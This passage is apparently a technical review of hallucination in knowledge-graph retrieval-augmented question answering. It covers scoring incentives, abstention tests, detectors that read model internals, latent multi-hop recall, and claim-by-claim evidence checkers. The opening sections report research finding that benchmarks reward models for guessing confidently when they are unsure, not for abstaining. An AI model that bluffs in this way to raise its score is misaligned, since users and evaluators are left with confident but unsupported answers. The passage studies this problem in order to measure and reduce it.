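Whether a system should name Minter depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, treats the model as a student taking an exam. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses *c* points, and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

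In the coach example, if one of the two names is right and the model's 2:1 preference reflects the real odds, Minter has a two-thirds chance of being correct. On average, naming him gains a third of a point when *c* = 1 and loses a third of a point when *c* = 3.

Hits@1, the usual score in the deletion experiments, sets *c* to zero, as do most of the tests developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave little or none. They add that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because such benchmarks still reward guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

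*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 journal version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error would have reversed the ranking.

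The same work tested a simple safeguard: a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, which would discourage a developer who looked only at accuracy. With one point deducted for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28.

These results support the argument about incentives, but that argument applies better to guessing than to gap-filling. A model that is 95% sure from memory that the coach is Minter should name him even when *c* = 9, although the triples contain nothing about the coach. Penalising errors would therefore remove the least reliable additions and leave the confident ones.

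Kalai and colleagues also derive a minimum error rate for facts a model recalls from memory. Their result applies to base models, which have had no training beyond learning from a large body of text, and to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text in a weak sense. The error rate should then be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An obscure person's employer may appear in only one article, whereas the coach of an American football team appears in thousands. Knowledge graphs probably also have the least information about obscure subjects, so a model may have to fill gaps most often where its memory is least reliable.

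These errors don't have to survive later training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) concludes that they are inevitable because no amount of past data can guarantee correct answers in an unlimited future. The coach question shows why both can be right. A system can't guarantee that a stored coach triple is still true, but it can detect that it has no coach triple and abstain.

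### Longer chains

Each extra hop makes the evidence more likely to be incomplete. If a search finds each needed triple with probability 0.9, and the failures are independent, it finds a complete chain 81% of the time for two hops, 73% for three and 66% for four. A rule that requires a complete chain cannot keep the right answer more often than that. A second, separate two-hop route to the answer raises the chance of finding at least one complete chain from 81% to about 96%.

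Li and Song warn that real failures are rarely independent. If a system matches "Steve Bisciotti" to the wrong entry in the graph, it at once loses the ownership triple and everything beyond it.

Uncertainty compounds in the same way when the model fills the links from memory. Suppose that each recalled link has a 0.8 chance of being right, again independently:

| Recalled links | Chance that all are right | Answer if *c* = 1? | Answer if *c* = 3? |
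|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.51 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.41 | no | no |

The threshold has to apply to the whole chain. A system that tests each link separately would approve every chain in the table, because 0.8 is above both thresholds.

If two such links are not independent, the chance that both are right could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. The final answer can also be right when a link is wrong. Li and Song ask when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series. The expected reasoning identifies the San Francisco Giants and then 2014, but a model can reach 2014 through the wrong team. The table therefore gives the chance that the reasoning is sound, which may be lower than the chance that the answer is correct.

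### How actual models respond to a stated penalty

The scoring argument assumes a test-taker that knows its chances of being right and tries to maximize its score. The journal version tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the equivalent penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

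*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar partial fit in Gemma 27B. When the prompt gave no threshold, the model tended to abstain if its confidence was below 38.6%, which would be the best policy if the penalty for an error were about 0.63 points. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so that a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 percentage points in the threshold.

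Smaller models barely follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, taken from successive stages of training. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts stated the confidence threshold but supplied no retrieved evidence. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed estimate of their chance of being correct. This happened on up to 40% of a model's questions.

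Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Training one of the models on examples with stated thresholds did not make it follow new thresholds consistently.

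An outside program can apply the threshold instead, using the probability that the model assigns to its answer being true. Moon first had to correct those probabilities using questions with known answers. When the correction came from one question set and the test questions from another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

These findings fit Mohammadi's pilot, in which adding one sentence to the prompt removed nearly all the gap-filling on parts the evidence didn't cover. The wording of the prompt can matter far more than the stated penalty for an error. If scoring rules shape models, they probably do so earlier, when developers train models and choose which versions to release. Kalai and colleagues make a plausible case for this, but the experiments in the journal version changed prompts and scores, not training, so they don't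 show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks.

Li and Song's theory is limited in a different way, because it covers only the statements and paths that a system displays. It takes the model's probabilities as given, so it can't explain why a model favours one name over another, or determine whether a name came from a remembered fact or a typical association. Neither theory explains why adding retrieved text that lacks the answer can make a model less likely to abstain.

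## Measurements inside the model and the detectors built on them

Researchers who have a model's weights can follow a prompt through the model and measure what each part contributes to the answer. A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. It updates these lists in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so a head can copy a coach's name from a triple in the prompt. A feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately, and researchers have found that these networks store much of what a model learned in training. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

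This division suggests a test for gap-filling. A model should rely mainly on attention when it copies a name from a triple, and mainly on its feed-forward networks when it recalls the name. Detectors built on this idea need attention weights, hidden states or gradients. Companies that sell access to closed models generally withhold these, so the detectors work only on models whose weights the developer has. A developer could run a closed model's answer through an open model instead, but the measurements would then describe the open model's processing.

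A score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones shows only a correlation. To show that something inside a model causes errors, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change.

### Attention to the path and closeness to the triples

Li, Han and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to KG-RAG, which they call GraphRAG, in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. They used MetaQA-1hop, a set of one-hop questions about films, such as what genre *Titanic* is. Each prompt contained 20 triples and an instruction to return only names. The triples always included the shortest path from the question's entity to the correct answer, and the rest were neighbouring triples.

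Their first score, Path Reliance Degree (PRD), measures how much attention goes to the shortest path. For each token of the answer and each attention head, let *a* be the share of attention on the tokens of the path triples and *b* the share on all other tokens. Then

PRD = the average of (*a* − *b*) over all layers, heads and answer tokens.

A head that puts 60% of its attention on the path and 40% elsewhere contributes 0.2. PRD ranges from −1 to 1, and Li and colleagues treat a high value as a warning that the model attends too much to one path and too little to the other triples.

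The second, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), measures how close the answer's hidden states are to the retrieved facts. The same model encodes each path triple and selected neighbouring triples, and averages the hidden states of each triple's tokens into one vector, *g*. If *h* is the hidden state of an answer token in one of the top layers, then

SAS = the average over answer tokens of the highest cos(*h*, *g*) for any triple.

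The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues interpret a low SAS as possible drift towards parametric knowledge.

They tested both scores on 5,000 answers from Llama 2 7B. Hallucinated answers had a lower SAS on average, by 0.60 standard deviations, and a slightly higher PRD, by 0.18. Splitting the answers at the median of each score gave these hallucination rates:

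| | Low PRD | High PRD |
|---|---|---|
| High SAS | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Low SAS | 22.2% | 10.9% |

More attention to the path went with more hallucination when SAS was high and less when it was low. Li and colleagues suggest that broad attention does the most harm when the model fails to absorb what it attends to. However, the "low PRD" answers hardly show broad attention. The two shares add up to 1, so the group averages of about 0.70 and 0.75 mean that roughly 85% and 88% of attention went to the path. Treating attention to the path as a fault is also odd for one-hop questions, since the path contains the answer. The study did not alter the model's attention or hidden states, so these results are correlations.

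### What the study counts as a hallucination

For this analysis, Li and colleagues labelled an answer truthful if it matched the answer key exactly or had a word-overlap F1 of at least 0.3 with it, and hallucinated otherwise. These labels don't separate gap-filling from other wrong answers. A wrong name recalled from memory, a name taken from the wrong triple and a refusal to answer would all be labelled hallucinated.

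The threshold also lets some unsupported answers through. If the answer key is "James Cameron", the answer "James Ivory" shares one word of two and has an F1 of 0.5, so it would pass as truthful. "James Cameron, Steven Spielberg" would also pass, with an F1 of 0.67. Li and colleagues mention only exact matching when they describe how they trained their detector. Exact matching would catch both errors, but it still compares the answer with a key, not with the evidence.

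The study's prompts also had no gaps for the model to fill, because every prompt contained the path to the answer. In the coach question, by contrast, the retrieved triples contain no path from Steve Bisciotti to the coach. The model would have no path tokens to attend to, so PRD would be −1 whatever the model answered.

Both scores also require the correct answer in advance, since the shortest path ends at that answer and the triples for SAS start from that path. A working system doesn't have that answer. It could use the model's own answer to find a path, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

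### GGA and its surface features

Li and colleagues built a detector, Graph Grounding and Alignment (GGA), from PRD, SAS and six features of the answer's text, including length, repetition and punctuation. They trained it on 37,500 labelled answers, holding back a fifth for validation. The table gives its AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, which would be 0.5 by chance. F1 here combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flagged answers that are actually hallucinated.

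| Detector | Llama 2 7B: AUC / F1 | Qwen2.5-7B: AUC / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GGA | 0.834 / 0.539 | 0.853 / 0.461 |
| Embedding divergence | 0.691 / 0.296 | 0.490 / 0.113 |
| BERTScore | 0.637 / 0.274 | 0.487 / 0.112 |
| Contradiction classifier | 0.574 / 0.257 | 0.504 / 0.115 |
| Perplexity | 0.458 / 0.256 | 0.494 / 0.109 |

Two further baselines, based on the model's token probabilities, did no better than chance. On Llama's answers, GGA caught 52% of the hallucinations, and 44% of its alarms were false.

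Most of GGA's lead comes from the surface features. With only PRD and SAS, the AUC was 0.657 on Llama and 0.673 on Qwen. SAS alone reached about 0.63 on both models, while PRD alone reached only 0.550 on Llama and 0.507 on Qwen. On Llama, the two internal scores together did worse than embedding divergence, which needs no access to the model. Li and colleagues did not report a detector using only the surface features, so it is unclear how much the internal scores add to them.

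The baselines were also weak. According to the paper's appendix, embedding divergence, BERTScore and the contradiction classifier compared each answer with the question, without using the triples. A detector that checks the answer's text against the evidence would be a stronger baseline.

### Copying and recall in ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind Think-on-Graph), an earlier detector for retrieved text, tries to measure copying and recall separately. It calculates two scores for each token a model writes.

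The External Context Score takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from a given head and averages their last-layer hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the new token's hidden state. A high score suggests that the model is using the context it attended to.

The Parametric Knowledge Score compares the hidden state just before and just after a feed-forward network. ReDeEP converts both states into next-token probabilities and measures the distance between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if they are identical. A high score suggests that the network added something from memory, but any other change in the prediction would also raise the score. Sun and colleagues describe both scores as approximations.

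The detector adds up the Parametric Knowledge Scores from selected layers, weighted by α, and subtracts the sum of the External Context Scores from selected heads, weighted by β. A high result means the model appears to recall a lot from its parameters and copy little from the context.

Sun and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions in which human annotators marked content that the retrieved material contradicted or did not support. These labels match gap-filling more closely than labels based on an answer key do. In one RAGTruth case, the retrieved passages mentioned that people can make sesame milk at home but didn't explain how. The model added that this involves grinding the seeds and mixing them with water, and it cited a passage for the method. The annotator noted that this might be correct but the passages did not state it.

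ReDeEP's results count such additions together with contradictions, so its accuracy on gap-filling alone is unknown. Sun and colleagues also restricted their study to accurate and relevant contexts. ReDeEP has two versions, one that scores single tokens and one that scores longer chunks. The table compares the AUC of the better version with that of the best competing method. Dolly is a second set of answers based on accurate contexts.

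| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP / best other | Dolly: ReDeEP / best other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 / 0.729 | 0.795 / 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 / 0.809 | 0.842 / 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 / 0.709 | 0.735 / 0.704 |

On RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP beat the runner-up, RAGAS, by only 0.017. RAGAS uses a second language model to check the answer's claims and doesn't require access to the first model's weights. ReDeEP, however, works without a second language model and ran about as fast as the quickest methods in the comparison.

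Adding the recall score to the context score improved detection only slightly. In the token version on RAGTruth, it raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.733 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.734 to 0.752 for Llama 3 8B. Failure to use the context was easier to detect than recall, although recall distinguishes a remembered coach from a retrieved one.

Recall may be especially hard to detect when the remembered fact is correct. Sun and colleagues found that Parametric Knowledge Scores were lower for truthful answers the model could also give without the context than for hallucinations. The context and the model's memory agreed in those truthful cases, so the result doesn't show what happens when the context lacks a link. But if recalling a familiar fact, such as the Steelers' home state, also produced a low score, ReDeEP would miss the same kind of gap-filling that answer keys miss.

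### Evidence from changing the model

To look for causes, Sun and colleagues also identified attention heads that tend to copy tokens and late feed-forward networks whose scores rose with hallucination. In one test, they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. In another, they multiplied the output of five of the feed-forward networks by ten. Each change disturbed the model's predictions of truthful answers more than the same change to nearby heads or networks did.

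This is causal evidence that those parts matter for producing a truthful answer. It is weaker evidence about what causes hallucinations in ordinary use, because random attention and a tenfold increase are far outside the model's normal range. The test also measured how probable the truthful text became, not whether the model wrote an unsupported statement instead.

A gentler intervention comes closer to answering that question. Whenever a token's hallucination score passed a threshold, the researchers strengthened the copying heads (multiplying them by 5 on RAGTruth and 2 on Dolly) and weakened the feed-forward networks (multiplying them by 0.2 on RAGTruth and 0.5 on Dolly). GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the unmodified model's. Changing the balance between the two parts therefore seems to affect the error rate. Since both parts changed at once, the result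 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from suppressing recall.

Another of their checks suggests that attention can be misleading as evidence of support. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases they examined with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4o judged that the heads had attended to the right part of the context. The information was lost somewhere later in the model. High attention to the ownership triples would therefore not show that an answer to the coach question came from them.

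*SEReDeEP* (2025) keeps ReDeEP's separation of context and memory and adds semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the meaning of the model's output.

### Tracing parts of an answer back to the context

A single score for a whole answer can't show which statement lacks evidence. SIRG, a detector that Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, introduced in January, traces each part of an answer to the text it depended on. It works as follows:

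1. Split the context into sentences and the answer into fragments.
2. For each token of the answer, start with the model's output and pass a contribution score backwards through the layers, dividing it among the inputs at every step. This technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, keeps the total constant.
3. Combine the scores of meaningful words, such as nouns, verbs and negations, into one link from each source fragment to each answer fragment.
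4. Keep the strongest links. A small language model reads each answer fragment together with its sources and judges whether it is a hallucination.
5. Flag the whole answer if the share of hallucinated fragments exceeds a chosen threshold.

Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated fragments depended more on the model's earlier text and less on the context. In the sesame milk case, the model cited the second passage for its method, but the trace led to the first and third passages and to the model's own earlier text. Catching such false citations would be useful in KG-RAG, where a model can present a remembered link as if it came from a triple.

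SIRG's F1 on RAGTruth was 76.6% for answers from Llama 7B and 81.8% for those from Llama 13B. The best competing method, LRP4RAG, reached 73.5% and 75.9%. It uses the same backward tracing but combines the scores of all tokens. On Dolly, SIRG led by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B (82.2% against 81.7%) and by 8.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B (89.7% against 80.8%).

These scores look less impressive when compared with a detector that puts every answer in the same class. The Llama 7B set has 510 hallucinated answers and 479 correct ones, so such a detector would get an F1 of 68% if the score is computed for hallucinated answers, or 65% if it is computed for correct ones. It is unclear from the paper which class was used. SelfCheckGPT's scores on the 13B set are arithmetically possible only if they were computed for hallucinated answers, but the discussion of SIRG's threshold reports recall for correct answers.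 If the two methods were scored on different classes, their F1 values aren't comparable.

To test whether the traces reflect what the model uses, Hu and colleagues added or masked the source fragments in order of their scores. Across 100 samples, the highest-scoring fragments changed the model's output the most, while changing fragments in random order had a more gradual effect. This is causal evidence that the traces pick out influential text, but it doesn't show that a model hallucinates because it relies on its own earlier text.

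Tracing takes a lot of computation because the system computes gradients for every token of the answer, and Hu and colleagues list the running time as a limitation. The final judgement comes from AlignScore, a 124-million-parameter model already trained to compare two pieces of text. The nine baselines don't include AlignScore without the traces, so ordinary text comparison could account for some of SIRG's accuracy.

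### Joining remembered facts without writing the middle step

A model may need to recall more than one link to fill a gap. If the search for the "Renegade" question had returned nothing, the model would have had to recall both the team and its home state. When a prompt asks for names only, as Li and colleagues' prompt did, the model has to connect the links without writing the intermediate answer. Researchers can test this latent recall using prompts and answers, without access to the model's weights.

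It is difficult to rule out shortcuts when testing whether a model joins two facts. To say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should recall 1984 and then the United States. It could also guess the United States because Johansson is American. The SOCRATES dataset, from 2024, excludes questions that allow such shortcuts. When the models could answer both halves of a question separately, the best models joined the facts about 80% of the time if the middle answer was a country, but about 5% of the time if it was a year. The middle answer also appeared in the hidden states more often for the types of question that models answered better, though this is only a correlation.

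Invented facts give the experimenter more control, because a model can't have seen their combination before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one from their original training.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model's higher layers often fail to use a middle entity that the model has correctly retrieved. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested a possible remedy on a synthetic corpus. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, answered almost none of their two-hop questions whose middle entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. They then built models that run their layers twice and pass the middle entity to the second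 run as if it were a new input token.

Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when Zhang and Chen trained them to predict only the answer. When they trained the model on every token, as developers normally do, its accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model still recalled both facts. Because they changed one design condition at a time, their results are stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of hidden states, although they come from a synthetic setting.

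Large commercial models have improved considerably at multi-hop reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) required models to answer immediately when asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (radon, number 86).

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
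| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Adding these numbers gave the model no information but raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%, perhaps by allowing more computation before the answer. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted replies that showed any reasoning as wrong, but allows for a small chance that some hidden reasoning remained.

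The type of fact also affected how well models joined facts. When Greenblatt kept only the facts that seemed best known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A single average is therefore not enough to judge a model's skill at joining facts. The scores also don't separate failures to join two facts from failures to recall one of them.

In KG-RAG the facts are usually in the prompt, which makes the task easier for a strong model. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible answer to each step and repeated the question and tables. The model then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

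Small models can fail even at combining a few short facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test with seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text surrounded the facts.

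Many KG-RAG experiments use models of about this size, though often with much more training. Such a model might answer wrongly because it failed to join two triples that were both in its prompt. Scoring against an answer key would not distinguish this error from one caused by a missing link. Asking the model to write out the middle step makes the facts easier to join and produces a separate statement to check against the evidence.

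### Models trained only on triples

With most language models, nobody knows exactly which facts were in the training data. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on triples from Google's Knowledge Graph. Given a head entity and a relation, the models had to supply the tail, with no retrieved evidence and no option to abstain. An answer counted as a hallucination if the data contained no such triple.

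Larger models and longer training produced fewer hallucinations on a fixed set of triples. Adding triples produced more hallucinations, because the models had more separate facts to memorise and each appeared only once per pass through the data. The experimenters set the model size, data and training time themselves, so these are causal findings about this kind of model.

Even on the smallest set, about 6.5 million triples, the largest and longest-trained model was wrong on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Reaching that rate required a model about ten times larger than standard guidelines for efficient training recommend, and at least 20 passes through the data. Always choosing the model's most probable answer reduced the error rate to 1.5%, but when a relation had several correct tails, such as the tracks on an album, the model then named fewer of them.

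Every model hallucinated at least half the time on triples absent from training. The correct answers on those triples must have come from patterns in other facts or lucky guesses. Training for many passes eventually worsened performance on unseen triples, so a model that remembers its facts better isn't necessarily better at inferring missing ones.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors on the models' answers. For some detectors they added an output layer to the original model, and for others they retrained all of its weights, so both kinds need access to the weights. Retraining all the weights worked better. In a test of detectors attached to different layers, the last layer, which detectors commonly use, often did not give the best results.

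Hron and colleagues' most cited result is that larger models' hallucinations were harder to detect. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually hallucinated. This area depends on how common hallucinations are, because precision does, although Hron and colleagues state otherwise. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers. If half of the answers are hallucinated, 89% of its flags are right. If only 5% are, 30% of its flags are right, although the detector is just as good at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones. The larger models made fewer errors, so this effect could explain part or all of their lower scores.

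False alarms are a problem for users of such a detector under either explanation. As a model improves, a growing share of the answers the detector flags may be correct, and a person or another program has to check them against the evidence.

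## Checking each claim in an answer against the retrieved evidence

Checking an answer's claims against the retrieved triples requires no access to the model that wrote it, so this method works on closed models, unlike detectors that read internal states. It can also show which link in an answer lacks evidence.

Current models still need such checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for hallucinations in summaries of supplied documents. The latest models from four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

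### Splitting, matching and labelling

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims simple enough to write as triples, and replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. Match the names in each claim to entities in the evidence, so that "the Ravens" and "Baltimore Ravens" count as the same team.
3. Look for a triple that states the claim, in either direction, or a chain of triples that entails it.
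4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not stated.

These labels come from fact-checking research. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), the FEVER dataset introduced the now standard scheme of "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info".

Suppose the retrieved evidence consists of the ownership triples, and a model answers the coach question with "Steve Bisciotti owns the Baltimore Ravens, and their head coach is John Harbaugh".

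| Claim | Matching evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Steve Bisciotti, owns, Baltimore Ravens) | the ownership triples | supported |
| (Baltimore Ravens, head coach, John Harbaugh) | none | not stated |

The answer needs both claims, so it fails as a whole.

If the search had also returned (Baltimore Ravens, head coach, Jesse Minter), that triple would contradict the second claim, assuming that a team has one head coach at a time and that the triple is current. Some relations have several correct tails, so the triple (Bolivia, borders, Brazil) does not contradict the claim that Bolivia borders Peru.

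Many KG-RAG systems answer with only a name, so the checker has to combine the question and the answer into a statement, such as "John Harbaugh coaches the team that Steve Bisciotti owns". It also has to identify the entity that links the two halves, here the team, before it can determine which half lacks evidence.

A language model usually assigns the labels, and it needs precise rules. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) forbids the judge model from marking a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses missing evidence with contradiction and overstates the number of false claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical claims against quotations, also separates claims that overstate a point in the quotation from claims that add a new one. For example, turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "6.5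 is required" overstates a point, while naming Harbaugh adds one.

### How strict the judge should be

A useful test of a judge counts both the unsupported claims it catches and the supported claims it wrongly rejects, because a judge that rejects everything will catch every unsupported claim. Osmanaj (2025), in *Offene Informationsextraktion zur Faktenprüfung großer Sprachmodelle*, a thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, measured both. For 60 biomedical questions about the thyroid, a language model wrote answers with subtle errors planted in them. The answers yielded 731 triples, of which 121 were labelled as hallucinated.

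GPT-4o then compared the triples from each answer with triples from the reference text. This method checks many answer triples per request, whereas earlier systems such as RefChecker check one. The table shows how much the instructions mattered.

| Method | Planted errors caught | Supported triples kept |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 100% | 24% |
| Short instructions | 45% | 95% |
| Detailed instructions | 91% | 63% |
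| Detailed instructions and brief reasoning | 88% | 82% |

Under the detailed instructions, the judge must reject any detail that the source doesn't confirm, "even if it is a real-world fact". Numbers, places and dates must also match exactly, so it is unclear from the thesis which rule had more effect. Even with the best prompt, only about half of the flagged triples were real errors (106 of 214), because supported triples greatly outnumbered planted errors. The judge caught about 90% of invented additions and 85% of small changes to details, such as 25% becoming 30%.

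The main public benchmark for this task, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets, which people labelled by comparing each claim with a document. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. Hobbs and Hinson give these as the best results on November 15, 2026:

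| System | Average | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 87.8% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 87.3% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 89.0% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 87.0% | 59.9% |

GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's own system, splits a claim into parts, has two or three models from different companies check them, and counts a contradiction only when two of the models agree. The other four are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. GauntletScore's exact average is 0.06 points above that of nimble-v4-max, far too small a difference to rank one above the other. Scores vary much more across datasets. The best checkers do well on RAGTruth but score only about ten points above guessing on ExpertQA.

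Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can also differ in how often they pass unsupported claims, the error that leaves gap-filling undetected. *EAVer* (2026) uses the term "false support rate" for the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) measured this rate on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. GPT-6 Astra and Jev had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 73.8% and 73.3%, but GPT-6 Astra passed 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev passed 23%. GPT-6 Astra also cost 187 times as much per claim. The evidence in these tests was text, so the rates may differ for triples.

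### Facts lost or added during extraction

A checker can only label the claims it extracts. If it extracts the ownership triple from the coach answer but drops the coaching triple, the answer passes. Extraction can also change a claim's meaning. Osmanaj gives the example of findings that "suggest" an effect of the thyroid hormone T3, which poor extraction turned into a claim that T3 itself suggests the effect.

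In KG-RAG the evidence already consists of triples, so only the answer has to be converted into them. Systems that check against text often convert the text into triples too, and this second conversion can also introduce errors. In *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model extracts one graph from the claim and another from the source document. A graph neural network, a model that combines each entity's features with those of its neighbours, turns each graph into a list of numbers. A second language model takes both lists and both texts as input and decides whether the document supports the claim.

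Across seven benchmarks, the graphs raised the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 65.3% to 71.1% and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 63.6% to 70.7%. Both scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (70.1%) but lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73.6%). The comparison with the unmodified models doesn't isolate the value of the graphs, because Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on 14,000 synthetic examples of the task, while the unmodified models had no such training.

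Poorly extracted graphs could make GraphCheck less accurate. In one example, a small Llama model left out which day an exam was cancelled and why, and GraphCheck then gave the wrong verdict. On PubHealth, a set of short health claims, adding graphs lowered Llama 3.3's score from 76.9% to 73.6%. GraphCheck also gives one verdict for the whole claim rather than labelling each triple, though it can highlight the relations that its graph network weighted most.

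*EAVer* scores the extraction of claims separately from their labels, so a missed claim shows in the scores even when the checker labels the rest accurately. *DeepFact* (2026) checks whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. This rule would correctly fail a sentence that names both Bisciotti and Harbaugh, but a reader wouldn't learn that only the coach was missing from the evidence.

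### Conclusions that need more than one triple

In the earlier currency example, one triple links Rift Valley Province to Kenya and another links Kenya to the Kenyan shilling. Together they support the answer that people in the province use the shilling, but a checker that compares claims with one triple at a time would reject it because no single triple links the province to the currency.

In *KEA Explain*, Haskins and Adams (2025) criticise such methods for ignoring the wider structure of the graph. Their system builds a graph from the answer and compares it with a graph of the evidence. It groups names with similar meanings, then measures how much structure the two graphs share using a graph kernel. The kernel labels each entity, repeatedly updates the label to include the neighbours' labels, and counts the labels the graphs share. The system flags an answer as hallucinated if the similarity,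 which runs from 0 to 1, falls below a threshold.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of chains. Before the comparison, KEA Explain keeps only the evidence triple most similar to each claim. If a claim rests on two triples, KEA Explain discards at least one of them unless another claim selects it. On two sets of news summaries, KEA Explain reached a balanced accuracy of 76.1% and 71.1%, with thresholds chosen to give the best result on each set. The strongest version of GraphEval, which checks each claim triple against the whole source text, reached 79.2% and 78.1%.

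The grouping step can also bring in outside knowledge. Haskins and Adams give "capital of France" and "Paris" as names the system would merge. Evidence that mentions only the capital of France could then match a claim about Paris, even though nothing in the evidence identifies the city.

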